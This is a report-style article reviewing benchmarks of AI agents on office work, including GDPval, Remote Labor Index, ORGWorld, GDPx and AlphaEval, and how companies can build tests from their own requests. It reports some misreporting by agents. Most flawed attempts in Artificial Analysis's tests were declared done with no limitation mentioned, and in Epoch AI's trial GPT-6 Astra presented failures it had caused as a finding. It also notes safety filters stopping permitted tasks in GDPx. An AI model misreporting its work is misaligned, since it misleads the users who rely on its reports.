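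The damage usually came from a few large errors rather than many small ones. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the loss in each of the three best models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of simulations contained such an error after two interactions and 38% after 20. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly introduced errors into it. A wrong figure is probably harder to notice than a missing page, so a short trial and a quick look at the output could easily make a model seem more reliable than it is.

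DELEGATE-52 probably overstates the losses in a well-designed office system. In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out the edited files in full. When Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic scaffold that could read files and run code, all four did slightly worse, including GPT 5.4 at 68.3%. But they didn't optimise this scaffold, and a commercial one that changes only the relevant lines might do better. Few people would ask for 20 major edits without looking at the document in between. GPT 5.4 also did much better on short documents, finishing with 91.4% on those of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on those of 10,000.

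The 25% figure also no longer describes the best systems. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Developers have since released stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which would probably lose less. It is less clear whether they handle a ledger as reliably as Python code.

### Coding scores and finished work

A better coding score could also make little difference to everyday work, even in programming. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied what happened when a US export control directive suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days from 12 June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type as SWE-bench, while Fable 5 scored 80%. The users hadn't chosen the timing, so Hua could compare the same people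 with and without the stronger model.

Hua measured the share of public pull requests from 297 Fable 5 users that were merged within seven days. To account for other changes over the same period, Hua used a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

Hua also examined five occasions in 2026 when developers upgraded to a newer Claude model. Among 1,208 developers, the merge rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). For the number of pull requests merged per week, Hua included a sixth upgrade and compared developers who switched with those who didn't. The switchers gained 2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%), so a moderate increase in output is still possible.

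The merge rate had little room to rise, since the developers who upgraded were already getting about 95% of their pull requests merged. In a sample from the suspension study, the developers who wrote the pull requests had merged 95% of them themselves, and most had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied, but not that the code was good. Hua also found no clear change in some outcomes with more room to improve, such as failures in automatic checks. But the study didn't measure how much time developers spent, and they returned to Fable 5 for only about 27% of their pull requests once it was available again.

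Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. The same could happen in an office. If a company only wants an agent to tidy contact lists, a model that solves harder programming problems may not help. If it wants market reports that current models can't write well, a more capable model might help a lot, but Hua's data can't show whether it would. Hua also cites an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by about 8%. That suggests general progress helps with office work, but it doesn't show that coding scores predict how much.

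### High correlations and low scores

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a model's office work is good enough to use. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. Suppose that a coding test has a difficulty of 1 on Ho and colleagues' scale and a test of market reports has a difficulty of 5, both with a slope of 1. For three imaginary models, their formula gives these scores:

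| Capability of the model | Coding test | Market reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 73% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 8% |
| 3.0 | 88% | 12% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But if the score is the share of reports a client could use, the best model still fails 88% of the time. Epoch AI publishes curves like these for real benchmarks, showing the expected score at each level of general capability. A company can't draw such a curve for its own reports until it has tried several models on them.

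Some published scores only rank models against each other. The GDPval results in Zhu's data use Elo, a chess system that rates players by their results against each other. A model gets a high rating if its work compares well with other models' work, even if none of its work is usable.

Even the top-scoring model can do poorly on professional spreadsheet work. Agents now get near-perfect results on some tests of operating office software, but a correct analysis takes more than operating the program. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists results for GDP.xlsx, the data vendor's own test of whether models can follow evidence through a workbook and give answers a professional could rely on. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 38.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 30.3%. GPT-6 Astra scores 22.9%.

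On Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, so a buyer who chose between the two by that coding score would have picked the worse model for these spreadsheets. Two tests by two companies prove little about models in general.

The link between coding and office work may also weaken. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. The evidence comes from AI research, not office work. The researchers had agents carry out open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This shows a gap at one point in time, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models to see whether it is growing.

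Developers can train a model on huge numbers of programming tasks because a computer can check the results. Laban and colleagues note that models do best in fields where such automatic checks are possible. A market report has no equivalent check, so models could improve more slowly at writing one than at coding. But Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training tasks for particular industries, which could narrow the gap. In either case, the relationship between coding scores and office-work scores would change, and a company that had worked out what a given coding score meant for its own reports would have to test again when new models came out.

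## What published tests of office work have found

Several organisations have tested agents on office work directly, so a company doesn't have to rely on coding scores alone. By December 2026, the best agents scored 98% on one of these tests and less than 20% on others. The tests differ in how much of a job the agent has to do and in whether they give credit for partly correct work.

### Operating office software

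The narrowest test covers the use of the software itself. Artificial Analysis built 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint for *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026). Each task has a short brief and some files to edit. The agent sees only screenshots and works by clicking and typing. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. In the firm's example, the agent fills in a missing total in a table of office supplies, and the program checks that the total is right and the other cells haven't changed.

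GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. They lost most of their points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 lost none on the other 50. The firm had meant to publish a benchmark but couldn't find fair ways to make the tasks hard enough to separate the leading models, so it published its findings instead. The leading models scored two or three points higher when they could run code instead of using the browser, and each attempt cost a third to a half as much.

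The remaining errors are easy to overlook. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported 349 as done without mentioning any limitation. Many of the errors came from misreading values on the screen. Rerunning the task often didn't help. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong every time.

### Single deliverables compared with a professional's

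GDPval, the OpenAI benchmark that includes the grant-risk tool, tests finished work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected its tasks from professionals in 44 occupations across nine large sectors of the US economy. OpenAI chose occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks listed in O\*NET involve no physical work. Experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's for the same task. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judge the model's work to be as good or better.

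The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. That figure is a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

Two equally good professionals doing the same tasks would each win or tie at least half the time, but neither would come close to 100% unless most comparisons were ties, so 100% isn't the natural target. A score of 47.6% therefore doesn't mean that the other 52.4% of the deliverables were unusable. A score of 70.9% also doesn't mean that a company could use that share unchecked, because some of the professionals' deliverables may have needed corrections too.

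Results also depend on file type. According to The Decoder (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was far behind the professionals on plain text. Its overall score was much better because PDFs, Excel files and other formats make up more than 80% of the deliverables. Part of that score may reflect good layout in those formats.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks. They expect higher-scoring models to be more useful, but point out that the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An employee often has to find out what the task is and who has the information before starting the deliverable.

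### Whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also compares agents with professionals, but on larger and more varied work. Its 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the platform Upwork, include architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements and data analyses. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the client ordered.

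Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards. They then had three reviewers judge each deliverable as a whole and used the majority decision.

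The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates for newer models: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

The overall rate of 15.8% may understate how well agents do on ordinary office documents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists report writing, data retrieval, and audio and image generation among the few areas where the early agents succeeded. Its projects also include work such as modeling an engagement ring in 3D, which matters little to a company that wants market reports. But some of the early agents' failures would matter in any trade. Reviewers found incomplete deliverables in 35.7% of failed projects, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%.

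*Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), has a wider range of tasks and no human judges. More than 250 experts contributed to it, many by submitting past projects that had taken them days or weeks. The June version has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and a program checks each result against the expert's own version or a rubric. Sun and colleagues therefore accept only tasks whose results a program can check. They would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", for example, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original.

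The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, scored below 50% on the easiest group of tasks and below 10% on the hardest. On average, the agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks in Zhu's data, so an agent can score high on technical work and very low on long professional projects. Developers have released several stronger models since June.

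### Workdays, specialist tasks and one organisation's own work

Employees also have to handle several duties at once and deal with interruptions. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) describes a benchmark of 56 simulated companies, published on 2 December. In each company, the agent works a nine-hour day with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. It handles routine requests and runs a project that spans several departments and includes parts only its colleagues can complete. The company handbook has 29 documents, and new tasks can arrive during the day (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026).

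In ORGWorld, a workday counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. *CoworkerBench* (2026) notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts written in advance, so real offices are probably less predictable.

GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers more specialised work. Its 206 tasks, developed with 14 specialist companies, span 11 fields, including finance, law, chip design and biology. The top score was 12% at the launch in early November (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% by 26 November. They describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software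 engineering, although it leads the overall ranking.

These low scores don't show that agents fail at four-fifths of ordinary specialist work. SemiAnalysis wanted to leave plenty of room for future models to improve, and it made the finance and legal tasks so hard that nearly every model scored zero on them at launch. Those tasks also use all-or-nothing grading by default. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems behave as intended), safety filters stopped some models from attempting tasks they might have been able to do.

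Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of its employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the rubric points on average.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, nevertheless count every task as a failure, because they would have rejected or revised the same work from a colleague. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if the rest of the report had been excellent, someone would have had to notice and fix that mistake before publishing it.

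Epoch AI published a second round in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 17 points more, or about 82%. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI would expect of a contractor when analysing a data centre, so whether they were ready for that task depended on which standard Epoch AI applied.

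| Test | Source of the tasks | What earns the score | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's office tasks | The firm's own | Each correct item in the saved files | 98% | December 2026 |
| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | Work that experts judge at least as good as a professional's | 70.9% | December 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance jobs | A whole project that a reasonable client would accept | 15.8% | July 2026 |
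| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks | Experts' projects | Automatic checks against an expert's version or a rubric | Below 10% | June 2026 |
| ORGWorld | Simulated companies | A day with every duty done and nothing prohibited | 69.6% | December 2026 |
| GDPx | 14 specialist companies | Varies; all-or-nothing by default in finance and law | 19.3% | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's own work | Tasks its staff do regularly | Each point met on a rubric for staff work | About 82% | November 2026 |

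### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scoring

The same agent can look nearly perfect or unreliable depending on the scoring rule. Suppose a market report has to meet 20 requirements, and an agent meets each one 97% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 97% with partial credit, but if a report must meet all 20 requirements to pass, about 54% of its reports would pass (0.97^20).

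The more requirements there are, the larger the difference becomes:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 10 | All 20 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |

In practice, errors are rarely independent, since one early mistake, such as choosing the wrong industry, can cause several others. With 20 requirements, an average score of 97% can mean a pass rate anywhere from 40% to 97%, depending on how the errors are spread across reports. If 3% of the reports missed every requirement and the rest were perfect, 97% would pass. If no report had more than one error, 40% would pass, because the average of 0.6 errors per report would mean that 60% had one.

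Errors can cluster, as they did in Artificial Analysis's results. The points Claude Opus 5.5 lost were all on two of the 52 tasks, so under an all-or-nothing rule it would still have passed at least 50 of them, or 96%.

Errors can also be spread over nearly every task, as *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) found for programming. The benchmark gives agents 101 software assignments in a simulated company, where they must get many of the requirements from 26 colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

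Xuan then gave the agents all the requirements at the start. For GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but the share of assignments completed didn't change. The improvements were evidently in assignments that still had other faults. They might save time for a manager who had to fix the remaining faults, but they wouldn't help one who needed finished software.

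All-or-nothing scoring can also exaggerate differences between models. If each of ORGWorld's workdays had 20 independent duties, an agent that fulfilled each duty 98% of the time would solve about 67% of the days, and one that fulfilled each duty 92% of the time would solve about 19%. The actual number of duties may differ, but the example shows how Claude Fable 5.2 could solve more than three times as many days as most of its competitors without being three times as reliable on each duty.

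Differences in scoring rules can't fully explain why the scores vary so much, however. ORGWorld has one of the strictest rules, yet its best score is more than four times the best score on the Remote Labor Index. One likely reason is that ORGWorld's companies have written procedures and a program can check the outcome, whereas a freelance client also judges whether a design looks professional.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' pass rate on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for a project. If longer projects just had more requirements of the same difficulty, agents would pass fewer of them, so length doesn't explain the low scores either. The type of work seems to matter more. Agents can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled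 person, such as transcribing music.

Results also depend on whether testers select the files an agent needs. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes an experiment with the reconstructed files of a real pharmaceutical company. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when experts selected the relevant files for each task, and 68.0% when the agents had everything the employee could see. If a deliverable had ten independent criteria, that difference would reduce the chance of meeting all of them from 7% to 2%. A company that gives an agent access to a whole shared drive should therefore expect worse results than those from a benchmark that supplies only the relevant files.

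### Whether the gap is closing

Measuring whether agents are improving requires a test that has scored successive models in much the same way. Scores from different tests can't show this, because a low score on a new benchmark may only mean that the benchmark is harder. ORGWorld and Artificial Analysis's office tasks are too new to show a trend, with only one round of results each.

GDPx and Epoch AI's trial are more useful because both cover the same two pairs of models:

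| Model and its successor | GDPx | Epoch AI's own work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 9.6%, then 19.3% | 65%, then 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, then Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.5%, then 16.4% | 65%, then about 82% |

Both newer models roughly doubled their predecessors' scores on GDPx, while Gemini 4 Carbon, which was on both leaderboards, stayed at 10.9%. On Epoch AI's tasks, only the Claude model improved. A company that upgraded to GPT-6.2 Astra because of its GDPx score might have noticed no improvement in work like Epoch AI's. But Epoch AI's average covers only a few tasks, so one or two unusual results could change it considerably.

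GDPval also shows improvement, over a longer period. The best score rose from 47.6% in the original study to 70.9% by December 2025. A 23-point gain in a few months is large, although it also reflects a change in the developer of the top-scoring model, from Anthropic to OpenAI.

The rise on the Remote Labor Index, from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, is harder to interpret because the testers also improved the agents' setup. Each agent could spend up to $30 per project in the first round and $50 in the July round, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to use. In July, the models also ran in stronger scaffolds with a wide range of professional software. A second agent inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

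The July results are easier to compare with one another. Claude Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same scaffold. Fable 5's higher spending limit may have contributed, but the testers set the limits so that agents would seldom reach them. Better scaffolds are as useful to a company as better models, but they make it hard to tell how much of the sixfold increase would carry over to the company's own software.

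Published tests also tend to understate how much routine work agents can already do. Benchmark makers want tasks that distinguish the leading models, so they have little reason to include work that all of them do well. Artificial Analysis decided against launching its benchmark for this reason, and SemiAnalysis looked for difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from their trial because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The model's average would have been higher with that task included.

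In Epoch AI's tests, the best score rose from 65% to about 82% of the rubric, but the number of tasks that met the employee standard stayed at zero. This roughly matches the earlier calculation. With 20 independent requirements, raising the success rate on each from 65% to 82% increases the chance of a perfect deliverable only from about 0.02% to 2%. Raising it from 82% to 97% would increase that chance to 54%. Complete successes can therefore remain rare for a long time and then quickly become common. Epoch AI has already begun to automate part of its charting.

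## Building a test from a company's own requests

Epoch AI could test agents on its own work because its staff knew what they wanted and what a good result looked like. Another company can do the same once it has turned requests written for colleagues into tasks that an agent can attempt and someone can grade. Lu and colleagues did this with seven companies to build AlphaEval, using a four-stage method. Unlike SWE-bench, which builds its tasks from finished bug fixes, AlphaEval started with work that companies wanted done, so Lu and colleagues also had to find out what would count as doing it properly.

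### From a request to a task

Lu and colleagues first chose the companies. They wanted real tasks that end in a complete report, program or analysis, and businesses that earn money from AI agents. They also looked for varied file types, experts who could help write the grading criteria, and a willingness to share anonymised data. Few companies meet every condition, so the team chose those that met as many as possible. Some partners don't sell agents but do suitable work, such as technology media that publish long industry analyses.

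The second stage, drawing out the requirements, took about a month per company, with at least one meeting a week and some visits. Each company first demonstrated its work from start to finish. The two sides then agreed on a part that could stand alone as a task. Finally, the company's experts supplied or checked the reference answers, often using past decisions. For the task of choosing candidates from their CVs, the reference answer is the list of people who got an interview.

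One partner, which handles clinical trial data, first described its need as "converting Word documents to JSON", a text format that software can read easily. The meetings showed that the task was more than reformatting and took four steps of reasoning. Someone has to work out the phases of the trial and their order, extract the rules that trigger each visit or procedure, match each item to the right field in an electronic form, and check the result against the trial's constraints. For example, a document might schedule a visit 21 days after the first dose, give or take three days. The software needs this as a starting event, an interval and a tolerance. An agent could get all three wrong and still produce valid JSON, so a test based on the partner's first description might have missed the mistakes that matter most.

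Lu and colleagues then discussed with the partner whether to test building the whole form or only calculating the visit dates, which they consider the core of the problem. In their published example, the agent receives the visit rules already in JSON and calculates the dates for a patient in a lung cancer trial. The task therefore leaves out much of the conversion the company had asked for. A good score shows that an agent can apply the rules, but not that it can extract them from a Word document. A company that narrows a task like this should write down what it has removed.

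In the third stage, the partners put each task into a standard package:

| Part of the package | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | The instructions in ordinary language, as precise or as vague as the original |
| Settings | The task's name, field and difficulty, the type of grading and the time limit |
| Input files | The PDFs, spreadsheets, images or other documents that the work requires |
| Grading script | The checks and their weights, with a reference answer where one exists |

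The agent works on the request and input files in an isolated copy of a computer system. With everything in one package, a company can run the same task on several agents, or on the same agent after an update.

Lu and colleagues keep the vagueness of the original requests because resolving it is part of the job. The request for a market report, for example, doesn't name the start-up's industry, so the agent has to decide on one, and the rest of the report depends on that decision. Some AlphaEval tasks are much less vague than others. The instructions for one app run to about 200 lines, and the procurement tasks specify how to break ties.

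A vague request is fair only if the agent has some way to find the missing information. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which also uses deliberately incomplete requests, requires agents to recover the missing context from the files they receive. A company can check its own requests by showing them to two employees who do that kind of work. If they disagree about what a request means, the grading should accept both readings.

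In the last stage, validation, the researchers ran leading agents on the tasks and reviewed them with each company, usually in three or four rounds. These trials can expose a rubric that rejects good work or accepts bad work, which is hard to notice before anyone has tried the task.

The finished benchmark covers six fields:

| Field | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 11 | Choose candidates to interview from their CVs |
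| Finance and investment | 22 | Write market reports (14), criticise start-ups' pitches (5), extract figures from annual reports (3) |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | Choose the cheapest suitable electronic boards (20), analyse bids and work on spreadsheets (3) |
| Software engineering | 11 | Build or modify mobile apps |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | Calculate visit dates for clinical trials (10), apply insurance and drug reimbursement rules (6) |
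| Technology research | 11 | Research a current topic and write a report with sources |

### Other sources of tasks

Companies and researchers can also get tasks in other ways, but they usually have less control when the tasks more closely resemble real work. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) concludes that expert-designed tasks have the most precisely stated requirements, while tasks set in a professional's workspace come closest to real delegation.

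In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked office workers to propose tasks from their own jobs, and received 1,715. Experts kept the 595 that reflected a real need and had a clear description and deliverable. Three senior experts then judged whether each task was long and difficult enough but still feasible for a person. They kept the 282 that at least two of them approved, and the researchers selected 100 of these.

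Zhou and colleagues then resolved ambiguities in the tasks, removed subjective requirements that they couldn't grade reliably, and rebuilt the input files with a language model's help to protect privacy. They tried to keep the casual wording. The tasks still reflect things that office workers need, but the first filter and the editing removed much of the vagueness that Lu and colleagues wanted to keep.

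Zhou and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with people. At least two annotators did each task without AI, and the average task took 2.32 hours. The best human submissions averaged 27.79 points out of 100, and the best of the five models tested scored 17.91. Without the human result, a reader might have thought the model fell more than 80% short of what an office worker can do.

WorkBuddy Bench has 50 office tasks. A team at the Chinese technology company Tencent built 30 of them from task specifications and the abilities it wanted to test, and 20 from generalised descriptions of office workflows. In one task, the agent combines a list of hospital wards, an admissions log and a policy on bed status into a workbook showing how full each ward was. The team studied what kinds of requests Tencent's users make and matched the mix of tasks to them, but wrote the requests itself. Because the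 benchmark uses no customer data, the team could publish all of it, including the reference solutions. However, an invented workspace contains only the complications its writers think of.

*WorkWorlds*, the experiment with a pharmaceutical company's reconstructed files, built the company before the tasks. The researchers first fixed the version of the company's records, the date and the employee's position, which together determine what the agent can see. They then added a task based on something that had happened at the company. In two of the six positions, the agent could see 775 files, most of them irrelevant to any one task. The agent therefore had to search for information as an employee would, but the researchers had to verify that those files contained the evidence for every grading criterion. Two reviewers checked all 72 criteria and found one real gap. Unlike at a real company, nobody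 changed the files while the agent was working.

Researchers have the most control when they write the tasks themselves. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, used 19 templates for jobs such as finding total sales in a customer database. Each template produced 30 versions with different random values, 570 tasks in all, and most models took the whole set eight times. The script that generates the values can also calculate the right answer, and a model can't have memorised that answer. But these tasks have no client with unstated expectations and no folder of partly relevant documents. Roig argues that companies mostly use agents for "very narrow, specialized, repetitive tasks", and where that is true, a template may be realistic enough.

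| Source of tasks | Gain in realism | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' requests (AlphaEval) | Real needs, vague wording, criteria from people in the trade | Companies decide what to share and may change their standards |
| Practitioners' proposals (OmegaUse-OfficeVal) | Real needs in natural language | The range depends on who proposes tasks, though editing restores much of the control |
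| Reconstructed workflows (WorkBuddy Bench) | A typical mix of jobs, incomplete requests | Little, since the authors invent the details |
| Company built before its tasks (WorkWorlds) | A search through all the files an employee can see | Builders must check that the evidence exists and is visible |
| Researchers' templates (Roig) | Common operations on files and databases | Almost none |

### The case for real requests

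Real requests show what people ask for, which researchers can misjudge even in a field they know well. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used agents in JetBrains' programming tools. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but well under half of the engineers' messages. In the rest, they asked the agent to explain code, answer questions, make plans, review work and so on. Few researchers know office work as well as they know programming, so their guesses about it are likely to be worse.

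The original wording also preserves the difference between what people ask for and what they need. A researcher writing a task about clinical data would probably have described the four steps, but the partner said "converting Word documents to JSON", and an agent in that company would have to handle requests like that.

Using real files in the test matters because finding the right information is often the hard part. In WorkWorlds, experts picked about nine files for each task. Agents that received only those files read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria, compared with 72.8% when they had everything the employee could see. Once they had found the evidence, they did about equally well in both settings. With the selected files, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 fell from 14.2 percentage points to 7.7. A buyer who tested the two models on hand-picked files would have underestimated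 how much better Opus 5 was at the job.

The selection also depends on who makes it. Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate on the same task by an average of 6.6 points, although both experts had more than ten years' experience. Experts can also leave out too much. On one task, agents did better with the full set of files than with either expert's selection, perhaps because related records helped them understand the evidence.

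The third argument is that the people who use the work can write better criteria for judging it. An investor who pays for market reports knows which mistakes would make a report useless, while a researcher has to guess. But many of the companies that helped write AlphaEval's criteria sell AI products, so the criteria may reflect what a supplier believes its customers want.

Past decisions are an imperfect standard too. AlphaEval compares an agent's choices with the real interview list, so an agent loses points for picking a good candidate whom the recruiters overlooked. The score measures agreement with the company's recruiters, which may be what the company wants but isn't the same as choosing the best people.

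### How companies test agents now

Two surveys suggest that few companies have anything like AlphaEval for their own work. For one of them, Lu and colleagues invited 50 firms, and 27 answered between December 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 63% had low confidence in their updates, 7% had none, and 26% had high confidence. Seven of the 27 had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and nine relied on inspecting a few model examples by hand. Three had a structured set of test cases with automatic grading. In 19 firms, developers did the testing alongside their other work.

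The survey can't show that better tests would raise confidence, because its answer options seem to have paired "high confidence" with having an established evaluation system and "low confidence" with lacking one. The sample of 27 is also small, and the firms had a reason to be interested in the subject.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider group, with 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed agents. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and tested their agents mostly on real users, through user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one.

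The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch with experts' answers, and four used existing material such as logs and support tickets. Pan and colleagues found a similar approach in several industries, where a team writes a few questions with trusted answers, collects real interactions, and has experts review the additions.

The interviews also show why benchmarks are rare. Some teams in regulated fields had no public data and spent months collecting and labelling their own. Others customised their agent so heavily for each client that no single test would work for all of them. A team whose agent handled insurance learned about its mistakes only later, from financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Human checking was the most common method in the survey, at 74%, although only 31 respondents answered that question. Pan and colleagues warn that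 their sample over-represents people in their own networks and companies that allow interviews.

The surveys show that many companies lack a dependable way to compare versions, and that the main obstacles are the expert time required and the difficulty of defining a correct result. Neither survey shows that companies with their own benchmarks choose better systems.

### Objections and replies

Lu and colleagues required, among other things, that companies be willing to share data, which probably rules out many banks, hospitals and law firms. Several of the paper's authors work at companies named in the task labels, such as HunterAI and Jiqizhixin. They know the work, but they also have a stake in how the benchmark presents it. Both problems weaken any general claim about how agents perform in industry. They matter much less to a company that tests agents on its own requests, as long as it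 includes departments that aren't enthusiastic about AI.

Confidentiality makes such tests hard to check. Lu and colleagues' partners hesitated to share grading criteria that contain competitive knowledge, and without the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects a bad answer or a bad rubric. Tencent objects to other AI vendors' closed benchmarks because outsiders can't rule out that they favour the vendor's own agent. Tencent's own benchmark is fully open, but the company concedes that models may later train on the published tasks.

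A company that only wants to choose a system doesn't have to convince outsiders, so it can keep its tasks private, which also keeps them out of training data. An employee who didn't write the tasks can check the grading. The company must still protect the files during the test. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have contracts that forbid model providers from training on their data.

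Standards can also change. Several of Lu and colleagues' partners demanded more as agents improved, so a score of 70% in December might represent better work than 70% in June. To keep scores comparable, a company can number each version of the criteria and save the agents' old deliverables. When the standard rises, it can grade the old work again to see how much of any change in score comes from the new criteria. This is better than never changing the criteria, which would leave the company measuring something it no longer cares about.

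Cost limits the number of tasks. WorkWorlds spent roughly $18,000 on an experiment with eight tasks, or $2,250 per task. About $13,000 paid for 110 hours of experts' time, and the rest paid for running and grading the agents. Lu and colleagues' method takes a month of meetings and several rounds of revision with each company, which is a considerable effort, although they write that it works "in minimal time". Part of the WorkWorlds cost came from running every task 24 times to compare two ways of selecting files, which a buyer doesn't need to do.

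*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, argues that a small, well-designed set of tasks can be more valid than a large one. But a company that shrinks its test by keeping the tasks that best separated last year's agents may misrank new ones. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), tasks selected this way reproduced the full ranking almost perfectly on Terminal-Bench, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation fell as low as 0.48 on SciCode. The selection had fitted the old agents too closely and worked less well for different ones.

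The most serious objection is that real requests aren't necessarily representative. Three kinds of job make up 44 of AlphaEval's 94 tasks: choosing electronic boards, writing market reports and calculating visit dates. The tasks are not a random sample of the seven companies' work, let alone of industry as a whole. This problem is common. According to *Measuring what Matters*, 27.0% of the benchmarks it reviewed used whatever material was conveniently available, and only 17.1% used random sampling or drew separately from different categories.

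Even tasks from usage logs can be unrepresentative. *DuMateBench* (2026) starts with sessions from an agent platform with millions of users, then discards those with a single message or little use of tools and files because they are too simple. This makes sense for a test of difficult work, but if most of a company's requests are simple, the results would make agents seem less useful to that company than they are. Unlike the other problems, this one is straightforward for a company to fix, by properly sampling its own requests.

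### Drawing a sample from a request log

Suppose an investment firm wants to know how many of its partners' requests an agent could handle. The firm should start with requests that partners sent to human analysts, for example by email or through a ticket system. The log of an AI tool the firm already uses would be easier to process, but people tend to send such a tool only requests they expect it to handle.

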